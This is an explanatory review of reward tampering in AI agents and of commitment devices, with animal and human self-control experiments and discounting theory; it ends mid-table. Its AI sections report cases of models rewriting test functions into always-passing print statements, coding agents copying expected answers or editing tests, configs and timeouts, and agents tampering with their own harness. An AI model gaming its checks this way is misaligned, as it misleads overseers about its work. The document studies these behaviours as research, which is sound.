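# Commitment Mechanisms That Restrict AI Agents' Access to Their Own Reward Signals

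## Reward signals, reward tampering and commitment devices

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that receives a numerical reward after it acts, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely in future. An agent that can reach the system that produces the reward may learn to change the reward instead of doing its task, which researchers call reward tampering. Because the reward steers learning, tampering also changes the agent itself. One remedy is access restriction, which limits what the agent can read, write or otherwise influence. People restrict themselves in similar ways to resist temptation, for instance with a savings account that blocks withdrawals until a date they choose. Economists call these arrangements commitment devices. It is an open question how far the comparison extends to artificial agents, including whether a restriction keeps an agent on its task and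 whether an agent would ever choose one.

The problem is easiest to see when the score comes from a test file that the agent can edit. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small language models programming puzzles from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. In one version of the training, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no instruction suggested it. After 200 training steps, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of its attempts at a separate set of puzzles, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B did so in 78.9%. When Wu and Tang trained the same models without write access and then gave them access only for the evaluation, the rates were 2.5% and 1.9%. The Phi model trained with write access was also worse at programming. With the tests locked, it solved 1.2% of the puzzles, compared with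 15.2% for the Phi model trained without write access.

Wu and Tang describe this as a stress test and do not claim that production systems grant such permissions. They also concede that locking the tests is generally simpler than their own remedy, which penalises a pattern in the model's internal activations. Restricting access is therefore easy and effective for one known file, but it becomes difficult when the thing to be locked is larger than a file.

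### The learning loop

In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the agent is in a state Sₜ at each time step t and takes an action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on Sₜ and Aₜ. Each state gives a reward Rₜ, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards. A learning agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, based on the rewards it has received.

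For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) use one of the simplest updates. They subtract a running average of past rewards from the new reward, then adjust the model's parameters to make the response more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Wu and Tang compare sixteen responses to the same prompt and give each a weight A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the response's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

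Suppose fifteen of the sixteen programs compile but fail, scoring 0.5 points each, and the sixteenth replaces the tests with print statements and scores 3.5. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the sixteenth response gets a weight of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. An honest solution would have received the same +3.9, because the update has no term that distinguishes it from tampering. The model doesn't need to see its reward for this to happen.

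### The number, the process and the intention

"Reward" can mean the number itself, here 3.5. It can also mean the reward process, which is everything that produces the number: the test function, the data it receives, and the people who maintain both. Or it can mean the outcome the designers wanted, which here is a program that solves the puzzle.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) formally distinguish observed reward from intended reward in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The observed reward is Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the implemented reward function's settings at time t. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* is the settings the designers had in mind. Ordinary treatments assume the two rewards are the same. But if Θₜ is part of the agent's environment, the agent can change it, and observed reward can rise while intended reward falls.

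### Tampering and its relatives

Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by an agent on its own reward process. "Inappropriate" needs a definition because a good assistant also influences the people who score it, for example by asking them what they meant. Everitt and colleagues define it by the designers' assumption that the implemented reward function will come to match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, typically that the agent doesn't interfere with the source code or the feedback that trains the function. Reward function tampering is influence on the function that breaks one of those conditions. The rewritten LeetCode tests are a clear example. In a hypothetical one, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which sets every reward to the maximum. Under this definition, nobody can detect tampering from behaviour alone,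 because doing so also requires knowing which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function.

Input tampering corrupts the inputs to the reward function but leaves the function itself intact. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Here too, some ways of influencing the input are permitted. A robot may change what its camera shows by turning its head, but not by taping a picture over the lens.

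Reward hacking is broader than reward tampering and covers any unintended route to a high score. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an agent in a boat-racing video game that never finished the race because it earned more points by circling the checkpoints endlessly. The score was a poor measure of racing, and the agent exploited it without touching the scoring code. Locking that code would have changed nothing, so even perfect access restriction cannot prevent all reward hacking.

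The older term "wireheading" comes from animal research. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats trigger the current themselves. The rats pressed compulsively and, according to Everitt and colleagues, forgot even to eat and sleep. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a machine counterpart, a cleaning robot that finds the memory address where its reward is stored and writes in the highest value that address can hold. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, whereas Majha and colleagues treat it as separate from specification gaming, which they also illustrate with the boat race. They conjecture that these two categories cover every way an agent's goals can diverge from its designers'. The practical distinction is much the same in both accounts, since better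 measurement would fix the boat race but the robot's problem can be fixed only by an agent design that denies it control of its reward.

Self-modification is a change in an agent's goals, policy or learning caused by its own actions. Reward tampering during training always causes some self-modification, because the inflated reward feeds into the next update. Phi-4-mini, for example, rewrote tests during training, and the resulting rewards reinforced that behavior. Agents modify themselves more literally when they edit their own harness, the code that surrounds a language model and supplies its tools and checks. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that these edits carry over from one round of improvement to the next, so the effects of a corrupted check can compound, whereas an ordinary cheat would end with its episode.

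### Two conditions for a motive

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal, a means of obtaining reward, as an event that the agent can cause and that increases its observed reward. Restricting the agent's access to its reward signal targets the first condition. Redesigning the objective targets the second, so that the agent can still tamper but gains nothing by doing so.

A short proof by Africa and Ting shows how strong the motive is when both conditions hold fully. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a tampering action is available in every state and always yields 1, while honest work yields at most r on average, with r below 1. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while working honestly once and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r, which is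 positive however much the agent values future rewards. The result depends heavily on its assumptions, since real tampering can fail, require effort or be unavailable.

Wu and Tang's training runs show that the second condition depends on how much reward tampering earns compared with honest solving. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but earned little because their own programs could not pass the tests they wrote. They turned to honest solving for a while, and when that also earned little, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that always passed. On easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to tampering, while the weaker Llama model still did. Limiting how many correct answers could count towards each update made both models tamper sooner. Neither model needs to have planned this, because trial and error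 finds the available route that earns more reward. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not assume that tampering requires advanced reasoning.

They doubt, however, that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents grow more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most defences. They therefore prefer the second condition. Their own designs were still principles in 2021, and they named practical algorithms and empirical tests as the next step.

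### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the theory uses causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the quantities it maximises (utility nodes), and circles represent everything else (chance nodes). A solid arrow means one thing may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

The designers want the agent's action A₁ to earn the reward R₂ by improving the next state of the world, S₂, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. If the agent can edit its reward function, its action can also affect the reward through the function's next setting, Θ₂, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Either of two changes breaks this second path. Removing write permission deletes the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂. Redesigning the objective so that the agent judges future states by its current reward function (current-RF optimization)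 deletes the arrow from Θ₂ to the reward it maximises.

In a causal diagram, an agent can have a motive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out a motive, but it can't establish one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible, and the actual effect may be zero. If every path from the variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only motive for influencing the variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that uses its camera only to navigate has a reason to clean the lens but not to paint on it.

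This analysis depends on drawing the diagram's arrows correctly. Majha and colleagues begin with an agent whose reward comes directly from the state of the world, which gives it no reason to falsify its observations. They then redraw the diagram with the reward computed from observations, as it must be in any real system, and the agent now has a motive to falsify them. Omitting an arrow amounts to claiming that one variable does not directly affect another, and relying on a lock involves the same kind of claim about what the agent can affect.

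### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement that removes a future option or makes it harder or less attractive to choose. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot.

The idea of commitment entered economics twice in the mid-1950s. Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining applied it to opponents. For example, a general who burns the bridges behind his army makes his threat to stand and fight believable. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, applied it to a person's own later self. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate ranks two delayed rewards the same way today and next month. Under any other pattern of discounting, the ranking can flip as the nearer reward approaches, and a person who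 foresees the flip has reason to prevent it. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits Strotz as the first theorist to explain the need for commitment in this way, though the behaviour was already familiar. Alfred Marshall had noticed poor households buying coal and alcohol in small, more expensive amounts rather than keeping a stock at home.

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) models a single person as a farsighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers. This division is metaphorical when applied to people, but machine learning involves two separate parties, a designer who plans and an agent that acts. Most restrictions on AI agents therefore come from someone other than the agent.

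The Ulysses story contains both chosen and imposed restrictions. Ulysses chose to be tied up, so he could hear the Sirens but not act. He also ordered his crew to wear wax in their ears, which stopped them hearing the song but left them free to act. An imposed restriction only requires that the agent fail to get round it. A chosen restriction also requires an action that binds the agent, and the agent must come to prefer that action to keeping its options open, as even pigeons have done in experiments. An agent that simply maximises observed reward counts the prospect of tampering as a gain, so by that measure it has no reason to bind itself.

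### Kinds of access

Designers overlook read access more easily than any other kind. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put three commercial coding agents in a folder where they could view and edit both the test cases and the script that ran them. On 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex copied expected answers into its program in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%, and neither edited a test. Google's Gemini CLI copied no answers but modified a test file in 0.7% of cases. On nine further problems, where the tests rejected some correct answers, the agents copied answers in between 22% and 44% of cases and edited neither the tests nor the script. Nine problems is a small sample, but the agents evidently needed only read access to cheat. Agents can also find solutions in less obvious places. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model retrieved the official fix for a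 bug from the project's version history, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes leftover build files that revealed the answer.

An agent with write access can also raise its score without editing the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues coding agents that changed configuration files, timeouts, retries or the selection of tests to run, any of which can turn a failure into a pass. *Maco-RL* isolates and restores protected test files so that an agent's edits to them don't affect its score.

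An agent without permission to access its reward signal may still control what the reward process receives. Africa and Ting cite a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. File permissions could not have prevented this, because the task required the robot to move the gripper.

The remaining way for an agent to tamper with its reward is to influence the people who provide it. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms shift their users' emotional state to generate more likes. Anthropic's example of the milder form is a model that praises a poem it has privately judged to be bad. Designers cannot put the people who judge an agent's work out of its reach, as they can a test file, because those people have to see the work to judge it.

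## Experiments on commitment with animals and people

Strotz and Schelling's work on commitment was theoretical. The experiments came from behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that explains what an animal or a person does by the consequences of similar acts in the past. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely, such as food for a hungry pigeon. B. F. Skinner, the best-known figure in the field, wrote a chapter on self-control in his textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) and treated it as a kind of behaviour to explain like any other.

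### Skinner's controlling response

In Skinner's account, self-control begins with an act that has conflicting consequences. Drinking makes a person confident and sociable for an evening, which makes further drinking more likely, but it also leads to hangovers and disapproval. Because of these punishments, the early stages of drinking come to produce guilt or shame. Anything the drinker does to make drinking less likely, such as emptying the house of alcohol, is then reinforced by relief from those feelings. Skinner called such an act a controlling response. It works by changing the conditions on which drinking, the controlled response, depends.

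Most of the techniques Skinner listed are also ways of controlling other people. The simplest is physical restraint, as when a person jams his hands into his pockets to stop biting his nails, leaves most of his money at home, or puts it in trust for himself. Someone who moves a box of candy out of sight can still reach it but has removed the cue for eating it. People can also change their appetite by having a light meal before a dinner, or their mood by rereading an insulting letter before answering it. Putting an alarm clock across the room or announcing a resolution to friends sets up something unpleasant that a person can end or avoid only by doing what he intended. Skinner found that one technique, doing something else so energetically that it crowds out the tempting act, had no counterpart in the control of others.

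He was much less sure that people can reward themselves. A man may refuse to see his friends until he has finished a job, but he could drop the work and see them at any moment, and something has to explain why he doesn't. A dieter who tightens his belt to make overeating uncomfortable can loosen it. Similarly, Wu and Tang's models could get full reward from a print statement without solving the puzzle. A reinforcer does little to strengthen work if it is available without doing the work.

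A list of techniques also doesn't explain why anyone uses them. Skinner wrote that it is easy to tell an alcoholic to throw away his supply, and that the main problem is getting him to do it. His answer was that other people arrange the consequences. Their disapproval of drinking makes the thought of it unpleasant, so throwing away the bottle becomes a relief. He concluded that society is responsible for the larger part of self-control. If he was right, whether an agent will restrict itself depends largely on who reinforces the restricting act, and with what.

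### Two cigarette cases

In 1968 Nathan Azrin and J. Powell described two cigarette cases that put this into practice with smokers. One locked itself for a time after the smoker took out a cigarette. Opening the other, which never locked, gave the smoker an electric shock. Powell and Azrin (1968) tested the second case with three smokers in *The effects of shock as a punisher for cigarette smoking*. A counter inside recorded the cigarettes, and participant observers checked the count. The three smoked less as the shocks got stronger, but their smoking returned to its earlier level when the shocks ended.

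Both devices fit the definition of a commitment device if the smoker takes one up voluntarily. A lock makes the reinforcer unavailable for a while, however much the smoker wants it, whereas a penalty leaves it available but discourages its use, so the outcome still depends on how much the smoker wants it. Three people are too few to say how large either effect is in general. The distinction between locks and penalties recurs in the animal experiments, where, unlike in the cigarette cases, the subject chooses the restriction without anyone suggesting it.

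### Choosing ahead of time

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported the standard experiment in 1972, in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*. A pigeon could peck one key to get 2 seconds of access to grain immediately, or another to get 4 seconds of access after a 4-second delay. The birds chose the immediate grain.

Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice, T seconds before this one. One option led, after T seconds, to the same two keys. The other led, also after T seconds, to only the key for the larger, delayed reward. When T was short, the birds chose the option that led to both keys and then took the immediate grain. When T was long, the same birds, which would not wait 4 seconds when they could have grain immediately, chose the option that left only the delayed reward.

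The usual explanation is that delay reduces the value of a reward steeply at first and more gradually later. A simple formula with this shape is hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k sets how quickly value falls with delay. At the earlier choice, the path that keeps both keys is worth only 2/(1 + kT), because on that path the bird will take the small reward, which is T seconds away. The restricted path is worth 4/(1 + k(T + 4)).

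| Seconds ahead (T) | Small reward, k = 1 | Large reward, k = 1 | Small reward, k = 3 | Large reward, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

With k = 1, the small reward is worth more than twice as much as the large one at the moment of choice. The two are worth the same 3 seconds earlier, and the large one is worth more 10 seconds earlier. The preference reverses because the extra 4-second wait matters much more when the small reward is available immediately than when it is already 10 seconds away.

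The value k = 1 is only illustrative. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate that, for pigeons in an experiment of this type, food lost 75% of its value in the first second of delay, which in the formula means k = 3. The preference still reverses at that value. Setting the two values equal gives T = 4 − 1/k, so the preference switches between 3 and 4 seconds ahead for any k of 1 or more. If k is 1/4 or less, the small reward is never worth more, so the bird has nothing to guard against.

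The same arithmetic supports Strotz's point about discounting at a constant rate. If each second multiplies value by a fixed fraction d, the small reward is worth 2dᵀ and the large one 4dᵀ⁺⁴. Both contain the factor dᵀ, so whichever is worth more at T = 0 is worth more at every T. But several models available in 1972 predicted the pigeons' reversal, and the experiment doesn't favor the hyperbola over the others.

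A similar reversal appears in people when probability replaces delay. In an experiment whose abstract is reprinted on the website Behaviorist Book Club, people strongly preferred a small, likely reward to a large, unlikely one when choosing directly between them. At an earlier stage, they could either commit to the large reward or keep the choice open, though they would then reach it only with some probability. They kept the choice open when that probability was high and committed to the large reward when it was low.

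### The minority that learned

The 1972 experiment made pigeons choose between two options, one of which restricted them. George Ainslie's *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974) tested whether pigeons would restrict themselves when they could also do nothing. If a bird pecked a lit key, it got a small amount of food immediately, and if it held off, it got a larger amount later. Most of the birds pecked on nearly every trial. Ainslie then lit a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the first key from becoming available. Three of the ten birds learned to peck this earlier key consistently, which committed them to waiting for the larger amount.

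Pigeons peck lit keys for many reasons, and will keep pecking a key that signals food even when pecking makes them lose the food. Ainslie therefore ran a version in which pecking the early key removed nothing. The three birds then left it alone, which showed that they had been pecking because of what the peck prevented. Their pecking was a controlling response in Skinner's sense, and food reinforced it without a community to disapprove of impatience.

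Only three of the ten birds learned to use the restriction, although all ten would have eaten more by doing so. Animals wait even less often without one. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes a review of three experiments in which the delayed option gave three times as much food, yet rats chose it only 20% of the time on average and pigeons 3%. In one experiment, impulsive pigeons got 34.6% of the food they could have had. By comparison, three in ten birds consistently waiting is a large improvement, and the restriction produced it without making the birds more patient.

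### Weak locks and lifted locks

Ainslie's birds could not undo their choice, but Green and Rachlin (1996), in *Commitment using punishment*, let pigeons change their minds and penalised them for it. They first adjusted the rewards and delays until the pigeons preferred a small immediate reward to a large delayed one, but preferred the large delayed one to the small reward followed by a long blackout of the chamber. The pigeons then chose between two paths. One led to the ordinary choice between the rewards, and the other led to the same choice with the blackout added after the small reward. The longer before the rewards the birds chose a path, the more they favoured the one with the penalty, as the pigeons in the 1972 experiment had favoured the path with the missing key.

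Birds that had chosen the penalised path sometimes took the small reward anyway and sat through the blackout, the outcome they had ranked last. Unlike a lock, a penalty can leave an agent worse off than if it had never committed itself, because the agent may end up with both the small reward and the punishment.

Logue and colleagues (1984), in *Responding during reinforcement delay in a self-control paradigm*, raised a related doubt about training. Earlier researchers had gradually changed the delays until some pigeons chose the larger, later food, and had taken this as a gain in self-control. But those birds generally could not reverse their choice. Logue and colleagues let eight pigeons do so. After a bird had picked the large reward, pecks on one key during the delay still produced the small one at once, while pecks on a second key did nothing. Some birds kept to their first choice and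 others abandoned it. They concluded that part of the earlier improvement may have come from the birds' inability to change their choice. The same caution applies to any learner whose good behaviour researchers have measured only when it could not reverse its choice.

People return to their old behaviour too. In *Commitment and self-control in a prisoner's dilemma game*, Locey and colleagues (2012) had participants play repeatedly against a computer, choosing to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting earned more immediately, but the computer copied the player's previous move, so each defection lowered what the player could earn in the next round. Participants could also give up a few points to press a button that fixed their move for the next five rounds. The button fixed cooperation for some participants and defection for others.

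Most participants with either button used it repeatedly despite the charge. Compared with a control group that had no button, those who could lock in cooperation eventually cooperated significantly more, while those who could lock in defection, which lost points over the session, cooperated significantly less. In a further condition that offered both buttons, participants strongly preferred the one for cooperation. In a second experiment, the researchers took the button away at the end of the session, and the extra cooperation did not last.

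### Willpower against restriction

Outside the laboratory, people restrict themselves fairly often. Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, mention students who set themselves deadlines with penalties. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the milder example of a student who goes to the library to write a term paper to get away from friends and television. These examples don't show how much restriction adds to willpower.

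Crockett and colleagues measured the difference with men who chose between erotic pictures they had rated beforehand. Each man could immediately see a picture he had rated slightly above neutral, or wait for one he had rated highly. All trials lasted equally long, so choosing the lesser picture saved no time and the best policy was always to wait.

The same choice came in four forms. In the Willpower task, the lesser picture remained available throughout the delay and the man had to keep refusing it. In the Choice task, he decided once, and a decision to wait was final. In the Opt-Out task, he could say he would wait but change his mind at any point. In the Precommitment task, he could remove the lesser picture in advance.

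In the first study, with 58 men, participants chose the better picture more often in the Precommitment task than in any of the other three. A second study, with about twenty men in a brain scanner, found the same advantage over the Willpower and Opt-Out tasks, but the difference from the Choice task was not statistically significant. The gain was smallest against the Choice task, which is the fairest comparison because it also made waiting irrevocable. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from being unable to reverse the decision. Stated intentions were less reliable, since a substantial number of men in the Opt-Out task gave up partway after saying they would wait, and more did so as the delay grew longer.

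More impulsive men gained more from precommitment, with a correlation of 0.62 in the first study and 0.50 in the second. Part of this correlation comes from how the researchers calculated it. They measured impulsivity by how often a man gave in during the Willpower task, and they measured his gain against an average that included the same task, so giving in more often by chance raises both numbers. The claim is still plausible, since a man who always waits has nothing to gain from precommitment.

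Crockett and colleagues also found that deciding to bind oneself engaged the lateral frontopolar cortex, near the front of the brain, whereas resisting the picture engaged other regions. They suggest that the frontopolar region anticipates failures of willpower and directs the other regions in response. With a sample of about twenty people, this is only a hypothesis, but it fits the behavioural results, which also suggest that restricting one's options and resisting temptation are separate abilities.

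### What people use a lock for

Hyperbolic discounting explains why a pigeon restricts itself well in advance. But in the picture experiments, the men decided whether to restrict themselves only moments before the lesser picture was available. Under hyperbolic discounting, a man who preferred the lesser picture at that moment had no reason to throw it away.

Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, tested two explanations of why people commit themselves in advance. They recruited 59 men aged 18 to 77 and lost the data of one. Each man did a delay task adapted from Crockett and colleagues, with waits of 4, 7 or 10 seconds, and a new task in which getting the better picture required physical effort. He had to squeeze a hand-grip device two, four or six times within 6 seconds, each time with at least half his maximum strength. Each task had 30 ordinary trials,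 in which the picture that required no wait or effort stayed available to the end, and 30 in which he could remove that picture beforehand. The men often chose to remove it, and they obtained the better picture more often when they had that option.

One explanation is that people block their access to a temptation because they expect to give in to it. In that model, willpower shrinks the value of the free picture by a factor ι between 0 and 1, and a man commits himself when the shrunken value is still higher than the value of the better picture. The other explanation is that a tempting alternative makes even the preferred option less attractive, because choosing that option means giving up the alternative. On this view, people remove the alternative to strengthen a motive they already have.

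The two models predict commitment in opposite circumstances. Suppose the better picture, with its effort counted, is worth 6 to a man and the free one 4. He prefers the better one and needs no protection, so under the willpower model he has no reason to commit. Under the motivation model he does, because removing the free picture raises his net motive from 2 to 6. If the better picture is worth only 3, the willpower model predicts that he will commit when ι is above 0.75, because his willpower would otherwise fail. The motivation model predicts that he will keep both options.

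Studer and colleagues found that the men's decisions fitted the motivation model but not the willpower model. The comparison can only rank the models the researchers tested, and the rewards were small and immediate. But if the result holds more widely, it limits what voluntary restriction can do, because people would commit to what they already favour and would not commit where temptation is strongest.

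### An option to be honest

In all these experiments the subject had to wait or work for a genuine reward. Ojima and Ikeda (2025), in *Commitment To Honesty*, studied a reward that participants could obtain by falsifying a report, so their experiment is the closest of the group to reward tampering. They recruited 2,077 adults in Japan to play 18 rounds of rock-paper-scissors online against a computer. Players chose a hand in their head, saw the computer's hand, and then reported which hand they had chosen. A win earned 60 points, a tie 30 and a loss nothing, and 10 points were worth about one yen. No one could check the reports, so a player could win every round by lying.

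Ojima and Ikeda could not detect individual lies, but an honest player wins one round in three on average, so a group that wins more often must contain cheats. They assigned 524 people to play under these rules. Another 528 could choose, in each round, to make a binding report of their hand before the computer showed its own, when they did not yet know which answer would pay. The remaining 1,025 had this option in half of their rounds, in random order.

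Cheating was about 64% lower in the group that always had the option than in the group that never had it. People in the mixed group also won more often in rounds without the option. The effect was strongest among those who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that comes easily. Ojima and Ikeda take this as a sign that the option helps impulsive people by making honesty easier. They also considered whether participants used the option to look good to a possible observer. If so, it should have worked better on people who thought false reports were socially undesirable, but it did not.

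The stakes were very low. An honest player could expect about 54 yen over the whole game, and a constant liar 108. Fewer people might bind themselves if more money were involved. Ojima and Ikeda cite a laboratory experiment by Caliari and Soraperra (2023) in which participants chose between a supervised lottery and one whose result they could misreport. Very few chose the supervised lottery when the other promised a higher return. Ojima and Ikeda also acknowledge that they did not register their analysis in advance, and their paper is a discussion draft.

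In the mixed group, the people who declined the option most often also won most when it was unavailable, which implies that they cheated most. Ojima and Ikeda propose that the frequency of refusal could measure a person's tendency to cheat. Declining the option made people more likely to decline it again, and its benefit shrank over the game. Both cheating and refusal rose faster in the mixed group, whose members had to play half of their rounds without the option.

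### Soft commitment

Rachlin came to think that blocking access to temptations was a less interesting part of self-control than soft commitment. Soft commitment is a pattern of behaviour that is difficult or awkward to interrupt once it has begun, although the temptation remains available and nothing prevents the interruption. On this view, an abstainer compares a long stretch of life with drinking to one without, and the value of the sober stretch belongs to the whole of it rather than to any single refused drink.

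Eric Siegel and Rachlin tested the idea with pigeons in 1995. When a single peck decided between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one, the birds mostly chose the small one. When they had to make 31 pecks and only the last determined the reward, they chose the larger one more often. They could switch keys before the last peck, but birds that started on the key for the larger reward tended to finish there. Other pigeons have persisted in the same way even when they gained nothing by it. In one procedure, the prospects of reward on two keys stayed constant however long a bird had worked at the first, but its rate of switching to the second still fell sharply the longer it had worked.

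Some of the older evidence fits this view. In the 1984 experiment by Logue and colleagues, nothing locked the pigeons into waiting, and those that received the most large rewards also tended to peck most often at a key that did nothing. Pecking that key may have helped them keep away from the one that would have ended the wait, as in Skinner's technique of doing something else.

The human experiments are less favourable to soft commitment. Players who had locked in cooperation five rounds at a time had ample practice at it and were earning more from it, yet their cooperation faded when Locey and colleagues removed the button. The men who only said they would wait did worse than those who removed the alternative. In Ojima and Ikeda's game, refusing to commit was the pattern that strengthened itself. Soft commitment is therefore a real effect, but repetition can entrench bad behaviour as easily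 as good, and none of these experiments shows that people can safely drop a lock after practising with it. They might be able to after months of practice instead of a single session.

### From living subjects to artificial agents

Of these results, Ainslie's applies most directly to AI agents. Three pigeons learned to remove a temptation from reinforcement alone, with no evident understanding of themselves. An artificial agent that learns by trial and error could in principle do the same. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) explains precommitment with a reinforcement learning model that combines several discount rates.

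But restricting their own choices earned the pigeons more grain, the same reward that tempted them, and their preferences reversed with distance, so they favored the larger amount when they chose far enough in advance. An agent that can tamper with its reward signal observes more reward by doing so, however far ahead it chooses, and the usual constant discount factor γ rules out a preference reversal. Such an agent lacks both of the conditions that made the restriction worth learning for the pigeons.

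People in the honesty experiment gave up expected money when they bound themselves, presumably because they also cared about being honest. An agent would need a similar motive that competes with the reward, or someone would have to reinforce the act of restricting access separately, as Skinner thought communities do for drinkers. Either arrangement could fail for the agents that most need it. The people who cheated most declined the honesty option most often, and a designer who relies on agents to volunteer may mainly restrict those that would have behaved well anyway.

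The evidence on whether the effects last applies more readily to restrictions that designers impose. Wu and Tang's models, trained with the tests locked, rarely rewrote them when given write access at evaluation, but they received no further training once they had access, so tampering could not be reinforced. The smokers and the prisoner's dilemma players continued to experience the old reinforcers after the restriction ended, and they returned to their old behaviour. An agent that continues to learn after its restrictions are relaxed is in the same situation as those people.

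These experiments studied whether subjects would choose a restriction, not whether they could defeat it. The pigeons could not rewire their chambers, and the human participants could not reprogram the computer that dealt out pictures or points. The experiments therefore cannot settle Everitt and colleagues' worry that capable agents may find a way around a restriction.

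## Theory of when a learning agent would restrict itself

Ainslie's three pigeons learned to remove a temptation because removing it earned them more food. Whether an artificial agent would learn to do the same depends first on how it discounts future rewards. Most reinforcement learning agents discount at a constant rate, so they gain nothing by giving up options. Agents that discount in other ways can gain from it, and researchers have built some.

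### Why a constant rate gives no motive

Under constant, or exponential, discounting, a reward of amount A after a delay of D steps is worth V = Aγᴰ. The pigeons' large reward, 4 after T + 4 steps, is therefore worth 2γ⁴ times as much as their small one, 2 after T steps. This ratio does not depend on T, so the agent's preference is the same however far ahead it chooses. It prefers the large reward if γ is above about 0.84 (at γ = 0.9 the ratio is 1.31) and the small one if γ is below that (at γ = 0.8 the ratio is 0.82).

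| Steps ahead (T) | Small reward, γ = 0.8 | Large reward, γ = 0.8 | Small reward, γ = 0.9 | Large reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Suppose the agent faces the pigeons' earlier choice, ten steps ahead, between keeping both options and keeping only the large reward. With γ = 0.8, the agent will take the small reward if both options stay open, which makes the open path worth 0.21. The restricted path is worth 0.18, so the agent would lose by restricting itself. With γ = 0.9, the agent will take the large reward on either path, so both are worth 0.92, and even a tiny penalty for restricting itself would make it choose the open path.

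*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces the constant discount rate to an assumption about risk. If an agent faces the same known risk of dying at every step, its chance of surviving D steps to collect its reward is γᴰ. If it doesn't know the risk, it has to average its chance of survival over the possible risks. For one natural distribution of beliefs about the risk, that average is 1/(1 + kD), the hyperbola that describes the pigeons' choices.

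However, uncertainty about risk isn't enough to reverse a preference. An agent that has survived ten steps has evidence that the risk is low. If it updates its beliefs on that evidence, then with k = 1 a reward four steps away keeps 11/15 of its value, compared with 1/5 under the original curve. The agent therefore still prefers the large reward, which is worth 2.9, to the small one, which is worth 2. The preference reverses only if the agent applies the original curve afresh at every moment, as the pigeons seem to do.

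### Several discount rates at once

Kurth-Nelson and Redish looked for a learning algorithm that would make the same choice as the pigeons. They used temporal difference learning, in which an agent stores a value for each state, equal to the discounted reward it expects from that state onwards. After each step, the agent adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the new state, and moves the stored value of the state it just left towards that total.

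In an examination of four published attempts to make a learning agent discount hyperbolically, three produced agents that could not precommit. They failed because discounting starts over at each change of state. With a discount rate of k = 1, the small reward is worth 2.00 at the moment of choice and the large one 0.80. If the algorithm passes only those two values back to earlier states, it shrinks both in the same proportion, so the small reward stays ahead however early the agent chooses.

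The model that succeeded, called µAgents, was their own, from *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009). It runs many simple learners in parallel, each with its own constant discount factor and its own set of values, and acts on their combined valuation. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γᴰ is exactly 1/(1 + D), the hyperbola with k = 1. Two learners are enough to show the effect:

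| Learner | Small reward, now | Large reward, now | Small reward, 10 steps ahead | Large reward, 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
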